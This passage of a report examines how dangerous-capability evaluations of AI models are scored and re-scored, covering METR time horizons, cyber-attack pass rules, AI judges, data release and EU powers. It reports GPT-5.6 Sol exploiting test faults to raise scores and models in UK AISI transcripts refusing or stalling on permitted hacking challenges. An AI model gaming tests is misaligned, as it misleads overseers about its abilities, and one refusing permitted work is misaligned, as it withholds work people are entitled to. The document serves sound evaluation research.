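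She needed the slope as well as the 50% horizon to make this table. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) lacks the slope for benchmarks that publish only an overall score, so it assumes an average one. In METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), 80% horizons were roughly one-fifth as long as 50% horizons. Applying that ratio to Opus 4.5's 50% horizon of 289 minutes gives an 80% horizon of 58 minutes, more than twice METR's figure.

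### Choosing a success rate

An attacker who can retry freely may manage with a low success rate, while one who would be caught after a single failure needs a high one. But retrying helps less than a 50% success rate suggests if the model fails some tasks every time. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. On METR's figures, ten attempts at each task would solve about two thirds of them, compared with almost all if every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success.

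The same pattern makes agents more dependable than the curve suggests. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's data in which requiring success in four runs out of four shortened the 50% horizon by a factor of 2.3 to 2.4. If tasks of the same length were equally hard and the runs were independent, the factor would be about seven at the average slope. Anyone setting a rule about repeated success should therefore measure it from the individual runs rather than calculate it from the curve.

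The uncertainty is large whichever rate she picks. METR's 95% range for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon on the original suite ran from under 2 hours to about 21 hours. In a 2026 post for METR, one of the method's main authors complained that many people overstate its precision.

### Three ways to count cheating

In June 2026, METR (2026) published three very different time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, all from the same runs. METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its score by exploiting faults in the test or breaking its rules instead of solving the task as intended. It flags possible cases using language models, keywords and manual checks, and several people then review them. It detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

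| A run with cheating counts as | 50% horizon | 95% range | The question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | How long a task does the model complete within the rules? |
| Nothing, because METR discards it | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | How well does the model do when it doesn't cheat? |
| A success | Over 270 hours | – | How long a task can it get past the scoring program by any means? |

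The rules can give very different success rates for the same runs. Suppose a model attempts a 20-hour task six times. It cheats in four attempts, solves the task without cheating in one, and fails in one. Its success rate is 1 in 6 if cheating counts as failure, 1 in 2 if the runs with cheating are dropped, and 5 in 6 if cheating counts as success. If it had cheated in all six, dropping those runs would leave no result for the task.

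The first rule suits a company that wants to know how much work it can hand over to a model. It may understate what the model can do, since a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it properly. The second rule avoids that penalty by excluding runs with cheating, but the remaining runs may not be typical, because models may cheat most on tasks they can't otherwise solve. METR had no runs left for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting range, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

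Someone worried about an agent that ignores its instructions might prefer the third rule. But that rule gives credit for exploiting faults in METR's scoring program, and a real target won't have the same faults. The 270-hour figure is also about nine times the length of the longest task in the suite. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to the news site The Decoder.

METR didn't consider any of the three numbers robust. The first and third depend on which runs it identified as cheating and how it counted them, and there was too little data for the second. METR adds that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, and nobody can change that wording afterwards. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

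All three estimates are above an 8-hour cut-off, although the range for the first extends below it. The model reaches a 40-hour cut-off under the second and third rules but not under the first.

### METR's correction of March 2026

METR's results can also change without anyone regrading a run. On 3 March 2026, it corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. The old method penalized steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. A strong model passes most of the tasks in the suite, so its 50% point lies among the longest tasks, where there are few data points to constrain the curve. A shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. According to METR (2026), the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. For weak models' 50% horizons and nearly all models' 80% horizons, the mistake had tended to make the estimates too low.

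A reported horizon of 9 hours could therefore have fallen to a little over 7, which matters to anyone with a cut-off of 8. METR also tested other reasonable choices, and the table shows how some of them affect the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6.

| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | 12 h |
| Count every run on tasks under 15 minutes as a success | 9 h |
| Adjust for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
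| Leave out the tasks that are public | 7 h 11 min |
| Leave out public tasks and adjust the times | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, better results on easy tasks counterintuitively produce a lower horizon. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on trivial tasks, so a few failures there flatten the whole curve. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

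The adjustment for human times in the third row is very uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual experts' times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of its own estimated times are within a factor of four. Such errors tend to exaggerate the lengths of the longest tasks, which inflates the horizons of the best models. METR couldn't rule out that the right correction is zero, or that it is 60%.

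METR suspects that the drop without public tasks comes from a few optimisation tasks at which Opus 4.6 is good. Training on the public tasks could also explain it, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them. A ministry with a cut-off of 8 hours would get opposite verdicts from the first two rows and the last three. METR notes that most of its alternative estimates stay within its already wide confidence intervals, and considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty.

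### What outsiders have done with METR's data

METR publishes its analysis code and run-level data for both its original task suite and the larger one that replaced it in January 2026. For each run, the data include the model, the task, the human time and whether the run succeeded. Outsiders can use these data to re-score the results with a different success-rate threshold, curve, or choice and weighting of tasks. They can't regrade individual runs from only a pass or fail result, and because about 85% of the tasks are private, they usually can't read what the model had to do.

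*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), from the University of California, Berkeley, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks of the newer suite. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Their model was better than METR's at predicting results on tasks not used to fit it. Two ministries with cut-offs of 5 and 25 minutes would therefore disagree much less than two with cut-offs of 1 and 5 hours, though both pairs differ by a factor of five.

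The online critique *How to game the METR plot* used METR's task list to count the tasks behind a result and found only 14 with estimated lengths of 1 to 4 hours, the range in which the best models of 2025 were advancing. The larger suite has 31 tasks of at least 8 hours, but METR has timed people on only 5 of them and estimated the rest. A 10-hour threshold therefore depends on estimates of how long the tasks take people.

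Zhao's own analysis required data beyond the published curves. Zhao proves that curves with the usual slopes are equally consistent with a risk of failure that falls, stays constant or rises as an agent gets further into a task. Several analysts had read the curves as evidence of a falling risk, which would be worrying for long attacks. Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish these possibilities. For five leading models on the original suite, the repeated runs count against a falling risk, but only under assumptions that can't be confirmed from the data. On the newer suite, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times.

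### Three pass rules for a simulated network attack

Anterola and colleagues propose a common cyber threshold that uses UK AISI's 32-step simulated network attack. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10. The table applies several pass rules to these results.

| Pass rule | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes at least once | Passes | Passes |
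| Finishes at least half the time | Fails | Passes |
| Finishes at least nine times in ten | Fails | Fails |
| Completes at least 20 steps on average | Unknown | Unknown |

Counting a task as passed if the model finishes it once is sensible when the threat is criminals who can attack hundreds of companies and need only one attack to succeed. If a model succeeds 20% of the time and each attempt is independent, it has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts.

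A rule that requires reliable success suits an attacker who gets only one chance, for example because the target would notice a failed attempt and fix the weakness. Ten attempts are too few to apply this rule with confidence. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 3% to 56% for GPT-5.5 and about 26% to 88% for Mythos Preview. Both intervals include 50%, so both entries in the second row are uncertain.

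The average number of steps completed can show progress long before any model finishes the attack, so it is a natural basis for the intermediate warning levels discussed earlier. It can't be calculated from the number of completed attacks. If GPT-5.5 completed no steps in its eight failed attempts, its average was 6.4 steps, but if it fell one step short each time, its average was 31.2. The same reasoning gives a range of 19.2 to 31.6 for Mythos Preview. She needs the number of steps completed in each attempt to apply the rule in the last row.

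An average can also hide the difference that matters most to a third party. On a 32-step attack, a model that always stops at step 16 and a model that finishes half its attempts and fails immediately in the rest both average 16 steps, but the first never completes the attack. If step 17 gives access to the company's most sensitive files, the third party might ignore the average and count the attempts that completed that step.

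### What 6,390 transcripts contained

In *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts*, the UK AI Security Institute analysed the transcripts behind its own pass rates. Nine models from two unnamed developers had each attempted 71 private hacking challenges ten times, producing 6,390 transcripts. Newer models solved more challenges, and the newest from each developer solved 55% of them at least once.

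The researchers first read a sample of failed attempts. They then measured the length of the transcripts, counted how often each model used its tools, searched for telltale phrases, and had another AI model label individual messages. They found several problems that the scores had concealed:

- One model refused to engage in at least 30% of its attempts. It typed its refusals into the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts.
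- In 31% of the transcripts of another model, one of the two with the best scores, there was a warning that the request might violate the developer's usage policy.
- Three models often stopped acting and instead told an absent user what to do, asked for more information or declared the task impossible.
- Two models hardly used their reasoning mode, even though the researchers had set it to "high".

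Dropping refused attempts changes some summary statistics more than others. If a model refuses 30% of its attempts and succeeds in 20% of all of them, an outsider who leaves out the refusals raises its success rate to about 29%. The share of challenges solved at least once would stay the same, because a refused attempt never counted as a success, unless the model had refused all ten attempts at some challenge and the outsider dropped that challenge too.

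One model refused in at least 30% of its attempts, and the institute said the model's pass rate might otherwise have been much higher, so only a new test could show what it can do.

Such checks are affordable. The institute spent about £30 having an AI model search 90 long transcripts for one feature. At that rate, searching all 6,390 would cost roughly £2,000. The institute only spot-checked the model's labels and acknowledges that a better study would measure their accuracy. It recommends that evaluators publish the results of such checks alongside their scores.

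### Grading by AI judges

A program can easily check whether an agent found a hidden password but not whether a written attack plan would work, so evaluators often have another AI model judge the plan using a rubric. The judge's standard can change the results a good deal. METR found that agents did substantially worse when it assessed their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

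An outsider can have a second judge grade the same work if she has the task, the rubric and whatever the first judge saw. She should expect the two judges to agree more on the order of the models than on their scores. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI judge with three human experts on chemical and biological requests. The AI judge ranked the models' responses in a broadly similar order to the experts, with correlations of 0.78 for how well the models resisted pressure to help and 0.63 for how usable their harmful answers were. But on a 100-point scale, its scores were 23.8 points higher than the experts' for resistance, which made the models look safer, and 18.4 points higher for usability, which made them look more dangerous.

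If the gap on the second measure were the same for every model, a score of 60 from the judge would correspond to about 42 from the experts. Someone with a cut-off of 50 would reach opposite verdicts from the two scores. Jin and colleagues use their judge only to rank models.

Changing the scaffold has a similar effect. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, used published task-by-task results from eight benchmarks to predict agents' performance on a whole benchmark from a selection of its tasks. For agents with unfamiliar scaffolds, the score predictions got much worse, but predicted and actual rankings still had a correlation of 0.90 or above. A threshold such as "at least as capable as last year's best model" should therefore be more reliable than "at least 60%" when the judge or scaffold changes, provided that the same judge grades both models.

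### How far a change of judge could move a score

Disagreement between two judges is hard to interpret without knowing how often the first judge disagrees with itself. Epstein (2026), in the preprint *Thumb on the scale*, measured both on 378 actions from a crisis exercise in which an AI referee decides how hard each action is and a die roll settles whether it succeeds. Epstein kept the die rolls fixed so that only the referee's rulings could change an outcome. Re-running a judge changed 3% to 6% of outcomes when it could only adjust a number from the rulebook, and 14% to 16% when it set the number freely. Replacing Claude Opus 5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro changed outcomes only about 3 percentage points more often than a re-run did, and the study's nine games were too few to confirm that difference.

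Epstein hasn't shown that rubric grading of AI agents behaves the same way, and the study measures consistency, not accuracy. But the approach is easy to copy. Suppose an evaluator's AI judge passes 60 of 200 attack plans. The scientist runs that judge on the same plans again, then gives them to a second AI judge.

| Grading | Plans passed | Outcomes that differ from the first grading |
|---|---|---|
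| First judge | 60 (30%) | – |
| First judge, run again | 62 (31%) | 8 (4%) |
| Second judge | 68 (34%) | 20 (10%) |

The second judge passed 14 plans that the first had failed and failed 6 that the first had passed, a net gain of 8 passes. She can report that changing the judge moved the pass rate from 30% to 34% and altered 10% of the outcomes, whereas grading twice with the same judge altered 4%. For any cut-off above 30% and up to 34%, the verdict depends on the judge.

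She needs both figures. If she knew only that the judges disagreed on 20 plans, the second judge's pass rate could be anywhere from 20% to 40%. If she knew only the two pass rates, she would miss most of the disagreement, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. In Epstein's exercise, a panel of four AI judges changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successes changed by only 8.

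Two AI judges can also make the same error, so she should have human experts grade a sample of the plans. That sample should include the plans on which the judges disagree and some on which they agree, because a shared error would be found only where they agree.

Epstein proposes that every evaluation with an AI judge include a short statement of how the judge worked, how often it ruled differently on the same case and how many rulings each conclusion rests on. One of the exercise's published findings rested on 15 rulings, and every re-run of a judge changed how often that finding appeared. Agent tests also depend on few results at the top of their range, where changing the grade on one of METR's five longest tasks could move a horizon more than changing several grades on short ones.

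## What evaluators should release and what they may withhold

Evaluators have good reasons to withhold some of what a test produces. For example, a scientist who wants to re-score 200 attack plans with a second AI judge needs the plans, which few evaluators would release. But many evaluators also withhold fairly harmless records, such as each participant's scores, and each omission leaves readers with fewer ways to re-score the result.

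### What others can do with raw results

Outsiders with the raw results can apply their own thresholds, find errors, combine studies, and revisit old tests when their view of the risk changes.

An average score can hide errors. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) re-ran three models on fourteen public benchmarks and compared the new scores with the official ones, answer by answer. On one reasoning test, the official record for a model called Pythia contained only empty answers, each scored zero. In the new run, Pythia did write answers, which got low scores but not zero. Anyone who had seen only the official average would have mistaken a technical fault for a lack of ability.

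Combining studies is useful because trials with human participants are usually small. Suppose three companies each run the invented test with 40 people per group, and each finds 2 workable sets of instructions without its model and 6 with it. Chance would produce a gap that large about 26% of the time, so each company could truthfully report no significant uplift. Together, the trials have 6 successes in 120 without a model and 18 in 120 with one, and chance would produce that gap less than 2% of the time. The combined result doesn't show which of the three models helps. The scientist can add up the counts if all three companies required nine correct steps. If one required eight and another all ten, she needs the marks for each step to score all the trials the same way.

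Old results become useful again when people change their minds about risk. Anthropic was able to re-score its earlier acquisition trial under a new rubric, presumably because it had kept the participants' plans. Similarly, a government that becomes more cautious after an outbreak will want to know which models already on the market would fail a stricter test, and it could find out in days if the results had been stored.

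### Why scoring code matters

Suppose a company asks a model 100 questions about making a virus, of which 60 are about obtaining materials and 40 are about laboratory problems. The model correctly answers 18 of the materials questions and 27 of the laboratory questions, and refuses 20 of the materials questions. The company's cut-off is 50%.

| Scoring rule | Calculation | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
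| Refusals are wrong, all questions count equally | 45 / 100 | 45% | Not reached |
| Leave out refusals | 45 / 80 | 56% | Reached |
| Laboratory questions count double | 72 / 140 | 51% | Reached |
| Leave out refusals and double the laboratory questions | 72 / 120 | 60% | Reached |

The rules for computing these figures differ by a line or two of code, and a company could call any of the figures "accuracy". Someone worried about theft of the model has a reason to leave out refusals, and someone who thinks attackers mostly fail in the laboratory has reason to give more weight to questions about laboratory work.

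The scientist also needs the code to reproduce the company's own figure. If the company reported 45% and she gets 56% from the same answers, they may score refusals differently, or one of them may have made a mistake. With the code, she can change one rule at a time and see which one changes the score.

Such discrepancies occur in practice. Batzner and colleagues cite LLaMA 65B, which scored 63.7 on a well-known multiple-choice benchmark with one piece of testing software and 48.8 with another. They also compared two programs that measure how well a model predicts text. For the same model and the same total error, one program gave 5.5 because it averaged the error over tokens (the word fragments a model reads), and the other gave 8.8 because it averaged over whole words.

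Scoring code includes written rules as well as software. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from the Canadian government department ISED, recommends that evaluators make clear the formula or code behind a score, the prompt and version of any AI judge, and the rubric they gave to human graders. The guide is part of a series by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government AI institutes. The network's *Best Practice* (2026) adds that evaluators should always use the same criteria, rubrics and graders when they compare models.

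### Five levels of release

The table orders releases from least to most informative. Each level includes everything in the rows above it.

| Level of release | In the invented test | What an outsider can change |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | "No significant uplift" | Nothing |
| Summary scores with uncertainty | 5 of 100 and 17 of 100, with a 95% range for the rise of 3.5 to 20.5 points | The cut-off for the rise, the significance level, and how sure she must be before she acts |
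| Item-level grades without content | 200 rows of ten marks, each "right", "wrong" or "blank" | The nine-step rule, the weight of each step, and the treatment of blanks |
| Full outputs | The 200 sets of instructions and the chat logs | The grading |
| Outputs with scoring code and test material | The task, the marking scheme and the software | Any single rule in the company's calculation (she can also run the test on another model) |

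Item-level grades offer the most benefit for the least risk. The invented company would publish 2,000 marks that contain no biology, and the scientist could use them to change nearly every part of the scoring except the marks. METR's run-level data are mostly of this kind. The main weakness of item-level grades is that they don't include the reason for a mark. Pythia's empty answers, for example, would have looked like ordinary failures in a table of grades.

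A company can also publish the program that adds up marks and runs the statistical test, along with the item-level grades, because the program is harmless. It can withhold the written rules for marking each step, which may amount to instructions for carrying out that step.

### Private access for chosen evaluators

Companies sometimes give outside evaluators access that the public doesn't get. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts this access by how deeply evaluators can examine the model, what information they receive, and how much time they have. It combines the first two criteria into three access levels.

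| Access level | Access to the model | Information about the company's own tests |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send it prompts and read its answers | Assertions, such as a yes or no to a question |
| AL2 | See some internals, such as the probability of each possible word, and train it on the evaluator's data | Methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals |
| AL3 | See all its internal calculations and train it freely | Full reports, thresholds and transcripts |

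Outside evaluators reportedly had access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for about a week, although the European Union's code of practice describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

Re-scoring depends almost entirely on the last column. An evaluator with complete access to a model can run excellent new tests and still not know how the company scored its old ones. At AL1, she might get no more than METR did when OpenAI confirmed that METR's findings didn't contradict its internal results, and she can't apply her own threshold to a confirmation like that.

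Charnock and colleagues move directly from sample sizes to full reports and transcripts, with no separate category for item-level grades. A company reluctant to share transcripts could share the grades instead.

### OpenEval and Every Eval Ever

In *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that releasing item-level data should become normal for every benchmark, whenever law and ethics allow. The releases would include each question, the test conditions, the model's response and its score. To show that this is feasible, they built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 questions.

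Jiang and colleagues took about 1,000 questions from part of bAbI, an older benchmark of simple reasoning, and grouped them by which ones models tended to get right or wrong together. A typical question states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. All 240 questions with the answer "sheep" formed a group of their own, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. The groups should have had little to do with the animal in the answer if the questions measured only deduction, so some models apparently tend to give certain animals as answers regardless of the question. A model that always answered "wolf" would get about a third of the questions right without deducing anything, and its average score wouldn't reveal this.

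Item-level data can also expose faulty questions. For each question, Jiang and colleagues calculated how closely success on it correlated with success on the rest of the benchmark. On a few questions, stronger models did no better than weaker ones, or did worse. Such a question may be ambiguous or have a wrong answer key. But the scientist should read the responses before she drops any of these questions, because if the most capable models are also the ones that refuse the most dangerous questions, the best questions in a biological test will look faulty.

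OpenEval collects results from widely used benchmarks, so it doesn't show that a company could do the same with a private test on bioweapons. The statistical methods also work less well when many of the models share training data, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge.

Every Eval Ever, by Batzner and colleagues, provides a common file format and a public database for evaluation results from any source. Each record includes who ran the test, the model, the settings, and whether a high score is good or bad. An optional second file holds the individual prompts, outputs and scores, including an agent's tool calls. Converters translate logs from three common testing programs, including UK AISI's. By May 2026, the database held over 200,000 summary results, originally in 31 different formats, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks.

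The format suits re-scoring because it keeps conflicting results side by side. Both scores for LLaMA 65B can be valid records, each with the software that produced it. Contributors can't alter an accepted record and must enter corrections separately, so a re-scorer can cite a fixed version. But the project accepts incomplete records to gather more of them, and the file with individual results is optional. A company could therefore adopt the format and publish only a summary score.

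Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built a tool that uses this database and benchmark descriptions to show readers what is missing. For each result, a card shows whether there is enough information to repeat the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether the score can be compared with others. Across about 102,000 results, they found that 96.5% of entries lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, and that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had scores from only one party.

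When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% limit in 94 of 181 cases. That figure probably overstates the real disagreement because the limit ignores chance variation, which alone can produce such a gap on a 100-question test. Still, a ministry that relies on a single reported score would usually have nothing to compare it with. The cards don't include grades or pass marks, and they can't include information that nobody published. According to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, consistent practices for transparent and reproducible evaluation are only beginning to emerge.

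### Hazardous content

Publishing a complete and correct answer about how to make a virus could help the attackers the test is about. ISED recommends transparency by default but would keep datasets containing such answers from the public. Evaluators should instead explain how they created and checked the dataset, describe its contents, and perhaps include invented examples. They can share more with trusted bodies such as governments, and with the developer, who needs the details of a flaw to fix it.

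Redaction helps if a scientist can make her judgment without the dangerous details. With the technical passages blacked out, she can still see whether the model refused, how many steps a participant attempted and when the conversation ended. But she can't judge whether a step is correct if its temperature and reagent are missing.

Grades are much safer to publish than answers, but they can still help an attacker. If a company named every step and gave five models' marks for each, an attacker could see which model to ask about purification. The company can reduce this risk by using broad labels such as "growing" and "purifying", but then the scientist can't single out the step she considers hardest.

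A third party can regrade hazardous answers only if someone shares them or grades them on its behalf. *BioDisclose* (2026), a benchmark of biomedical safety, has typical terms for supervised access. Applicants state their purpose, their institution and how they will protect the data, and agree not to share restricted material. They may get only the part they need for the stated purpose, which makes it hard to look for problems nobody suspected. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse hazardous biology questions, will be available to AI developers, but biosecurity specialists who want to measure what a model can still do after safeguards would need additional vetting.

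A custodian is an independent body that stores the full record and decides who may use it. MLCommons, an industry consortium, keeps complete responses and scoring records for authorised auditors, withholds its decision thresholds and aggregation rules from the public, and treats every publication as irreversible (*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, 2026). A custodian could also regrade the 200 sets of instructions using the scientist's marking scheme and send her only the marks. Charnock and colleagues discuss secure software that could automate this kind of work, but they think it needs to become faster and easier to use.

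Even when supervised access works well, readers can't check the scientist's scoring. They can read her published conclusion, but they are in the same position she was in with the company's scoring before she had access. It helps if the custodian confirms that her scoring rules give the result she reports.

Danger in one part of an evaluation does not justify keeping the whole evaluation secret. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) sensibly proposes that biological data be open by default, with controls that cover only a narrow set of new data and become stricter as the hazard increases. By that standard, a company could withhold its participants' instructions and publish their scores.

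### Leaked questions and known cut-offs

Developers train models on text from the internet, so a published test can end up in the training data of the models it is meant to measure. A model that has memorised the answers to a dangerous-capability test will look more dangerous than it is. A developer who wants a low score could instead train a model to refuse or miss the published questions, though the model might still answer similar ones.

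ISED thinks evaluators must withhold a large share of their questions to reduce the problem substantially, because developers can use the released ones to generate many similar ones. Jiang and colleagues reply that openness also helps, since honest developers can filter out questions they know about and outsiders can look for signs of memorisation. They think their proposal is compatible with holding back some questions, giving access only to verified researchers, or releasing everything after a delay. They concede that nobody yet knows how well these safeguards work.

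A delayed release answers most of this objection. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes a sealed exam, after which the organisers publish the tasks, scoring scripts and testing software. A leak can't change the results of models that have already taken the test, so those results can still be re-scored. The evaluator must later write new questions, which may be easy for arithmetic puzzles but is laborious for something like SecureBio's virology test, which needed virologists to write 322 questions from experience.

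If SecureBio released 100 of those questions and withheld the rest, the scientist could check what the test measures, but she would have less data to re-score. For a model that gets half the questions right, the 95% confidence interval would be about plus or minus 10 percentage points with 100 questions and 5.5 with all 322. An evaluator can avoid this loss by publishing the grades for every question and the wording of only some.

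A public body can also keep the questions and run the test itself. Defense One (2026) reports that NIST has started a voluntary programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, using common metrics and scoring. The programme begins with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, but the same arrangement could work for a dangerous-capability test.

Developers may also tune their work to a known cut-off. If a company knows that a rise of 15 points triggers safeguards, it might stop improving its elicitation at 14. Keeping the cut-off secret would make this harder, but outsiders couldn't tell whether the evaluator had chosen it after seeing the results. That makes secrecy a poor choice for a test whose verdict others are meant to check.

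 Re-scoring itself reduces the problem, because a company that aims for 14 points gains nothing with a ministry whose cut-off is 10.

### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

Participants in an uplift study may not want strangers to know that they planned an attack, or how badly they did. Evaluators can release item-level grades without names, but a row can still identify someone if it includes their age, degree and employer. Evaluators can instead use broad bands, such as "no biology after school", and merge any band that contains only a few people. Third parties then can't define a novice more narrowly than those bands allow. Chat logs are harder to anonymise because people mention their jobs and families in passing, so evaluators should release them only under supervision. Evaluators should also ask for consent to share data before the study, when it is easy to ask.

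Companies often object that information is proprietary. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) scored ten developers on 100 kinds of disclosure. For 82 of these, at least one developer met the standard, but no developer met more than 54. The scores are old, and most of the items have little to do with dangerous capabilities, but comparing developers is a useful way to test a claim of secrecy. A company has a weak case for calling its item-level grades a trade secret if a competitor already publishes its own.

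The objection is stronger for full transcripts, which can reveal how a company's scaffolding works. Charnock and colleagues suggest redacting sensitive details that aren't central to the result, and using confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and reading rooms on the company's premises. The scientist should check whether a confidentiality agreement forbids her to publish her verdict and the counts behind it. If it does, she can't contribute to a public decision, even though she has access to the transcripts.

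Effort and expense are weak reasons to withhold grades. Jiang and colleagues point out that the responses already exist, so the extra work is mainly converting, checking and uploading them. By comparison, Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the tests in their database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial alone cost $1.9 million. Redacting transcripts would take much more work than releasing grades. At ten minutes each, the 6,390 transcripts that the UK AI Security Institute analysed would take one person more than six months. An evaluator could reasonably redact a random sample instead.

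### Misleading reanalysis

The more data an evaluator releases, the more outcomes a critic can test, and the more likely it is that one will look alarming or reassuring by chance. In the invented test, she could run ten comparisons if she had the marks for each step, but only one if she had just the two totals.

Redaction and anonymisation do not prevent selective reporting by an outside scientist. Supervised access helps somewhat if the custodian records her plan in advance and logs every analysis, because readers can then see whether she reported only one of twelve results. But if the company decides who gets access, it can favour critics who are likely to agree with it.

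The risk that critics will publish misleading reanalyses is a poor reason to withhold data. A company that keeps its results private can just as easily choose a flattering analysis, and nobody else can check it. If the data and both sides' code are public, a third party can repeat a critic's calculation and show how much the result depends on the critic's choices.

### Where withholding is justified

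Evaluators are right to keep some material from the public. The table lists this material, who should still have access to it, and what other outsiders lose without it.

| Withheld material | Who should still see it | What other outsiders can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous answers and marking schemes | Vetted experts or a custodian | Regrade the answers |
| Questions still in use | A custodian, until the evaluator replaces them | Judge what the test measures, or run it on another model |
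| Methods of getting round safeguards | The developer and government institutes | Check whether the attack was a serious attempt |
| Chat logs with personal details | Researchers under an agreement | See how people used the model and where it refused |
| Proprietary scaffolding | Outside evaluators under an agreement | Judge how far better tools might raise the score |

Evaluators should state what they have withheld and why. They rarely need to withhold sample sizes, success counts, the decision rule or the program that applies it. They also rarely need to withhold item-level grades, once they have removed personal details and any labels that would guide an attacker.

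Losing the grading details hurts the scientist most, because a few borderline marks can reverse a verdict. In the invented test, six people's ninth step was in doubt, and a table of "right" and "wrong" would hide that doubt. The company could publish each biologist's marks separately, or allow a third mark for "borderline". Either would reveal no more biology than the original table, and the scientist could work out the result under both a strict and a generous standard.

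## What regulators can demand and decide

A government can order a company to hand over records it would never publish. Such an order may be the only way for the scientist at the health ministry to see the borderline marks behind the invented test. But a regulator that can read the evidence can't necessarily overrule the company's verdict. The EU, California and New York leave the choice of threshold to the developer, and Illinois apparently does too. Of these, only the EU clearly lets a public authority restrict a model that its developer has judged safe.

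### The EU's powers over advanced models

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to address risks of large-scale harm, including from biological weapons and cyber attacks, but it sets no numerical limit on uplift. The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the office can request technical documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines.

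The Commission normally begins an investigation by requesting documents. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. A company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine. If the answers aren't enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. Its request for access must state the legal basis, the reasons and a deadline, and the company must then comply, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*.

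A further regulation governs how these evaluations work. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* says the regulation took effect on 10 August 2026 and covers the technical means of access and the selection of independent experts. The law firm CMS described the draft as allowing the Commission to require access to a model's source code, its weights and the infrastructure that hosts it.

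The power to demand documents is more useful for re-scoring than the power to access a model, because model access doesn't include the results of old tests. To regrade the instructions from the invented test, the AI Office would have to ask for them under Article 91 and argue that it needs them to check compliance. The article's wording seems broad enough for that, although no public case has tested it.

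If the Commission finds a risk, it can also require the company to reduce it and, in extreme cases, can restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports. The test is whether the company has dealt adequately with the risk. The AI Office could therefore accept the 12-point rise, agree that the company applied its own cut-off of 15 correctly, and still conclude that the model needs stronger safeguards. It would have to justify that conclusion without a number from the Act, and the company could challenge it in court.

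If the scientist works for the health ministry of an EU country, she can't use these powers herself, because the AI Office supervises general-purpose models and national authorities supervise other kinds of AI system. She would have to persuade the AI Office, or the panel of independent scientists that advises it, that the company's threshold is too high.

### The Code of Practice

The AI Act's duties are broad, so the EU has a voluntary Code of Practice that describes one way to meet them. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to providers of models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable models. It calls for at least state-of-the-art methods unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter's minimum standard far above current industry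 practice.

Signatories must specify in advance what makes a risk acceptable, then decide on that basis whether to go ahead with a model. For the main dangers, the chapter calls for measurable risk tiers defined by capabilities, including at least one the model hasn't reached. A phrase such as "functionally substitute" would not be enough unless the company also named a measurement. The company still chooses the measurement and the threshold, but it has to justify them.

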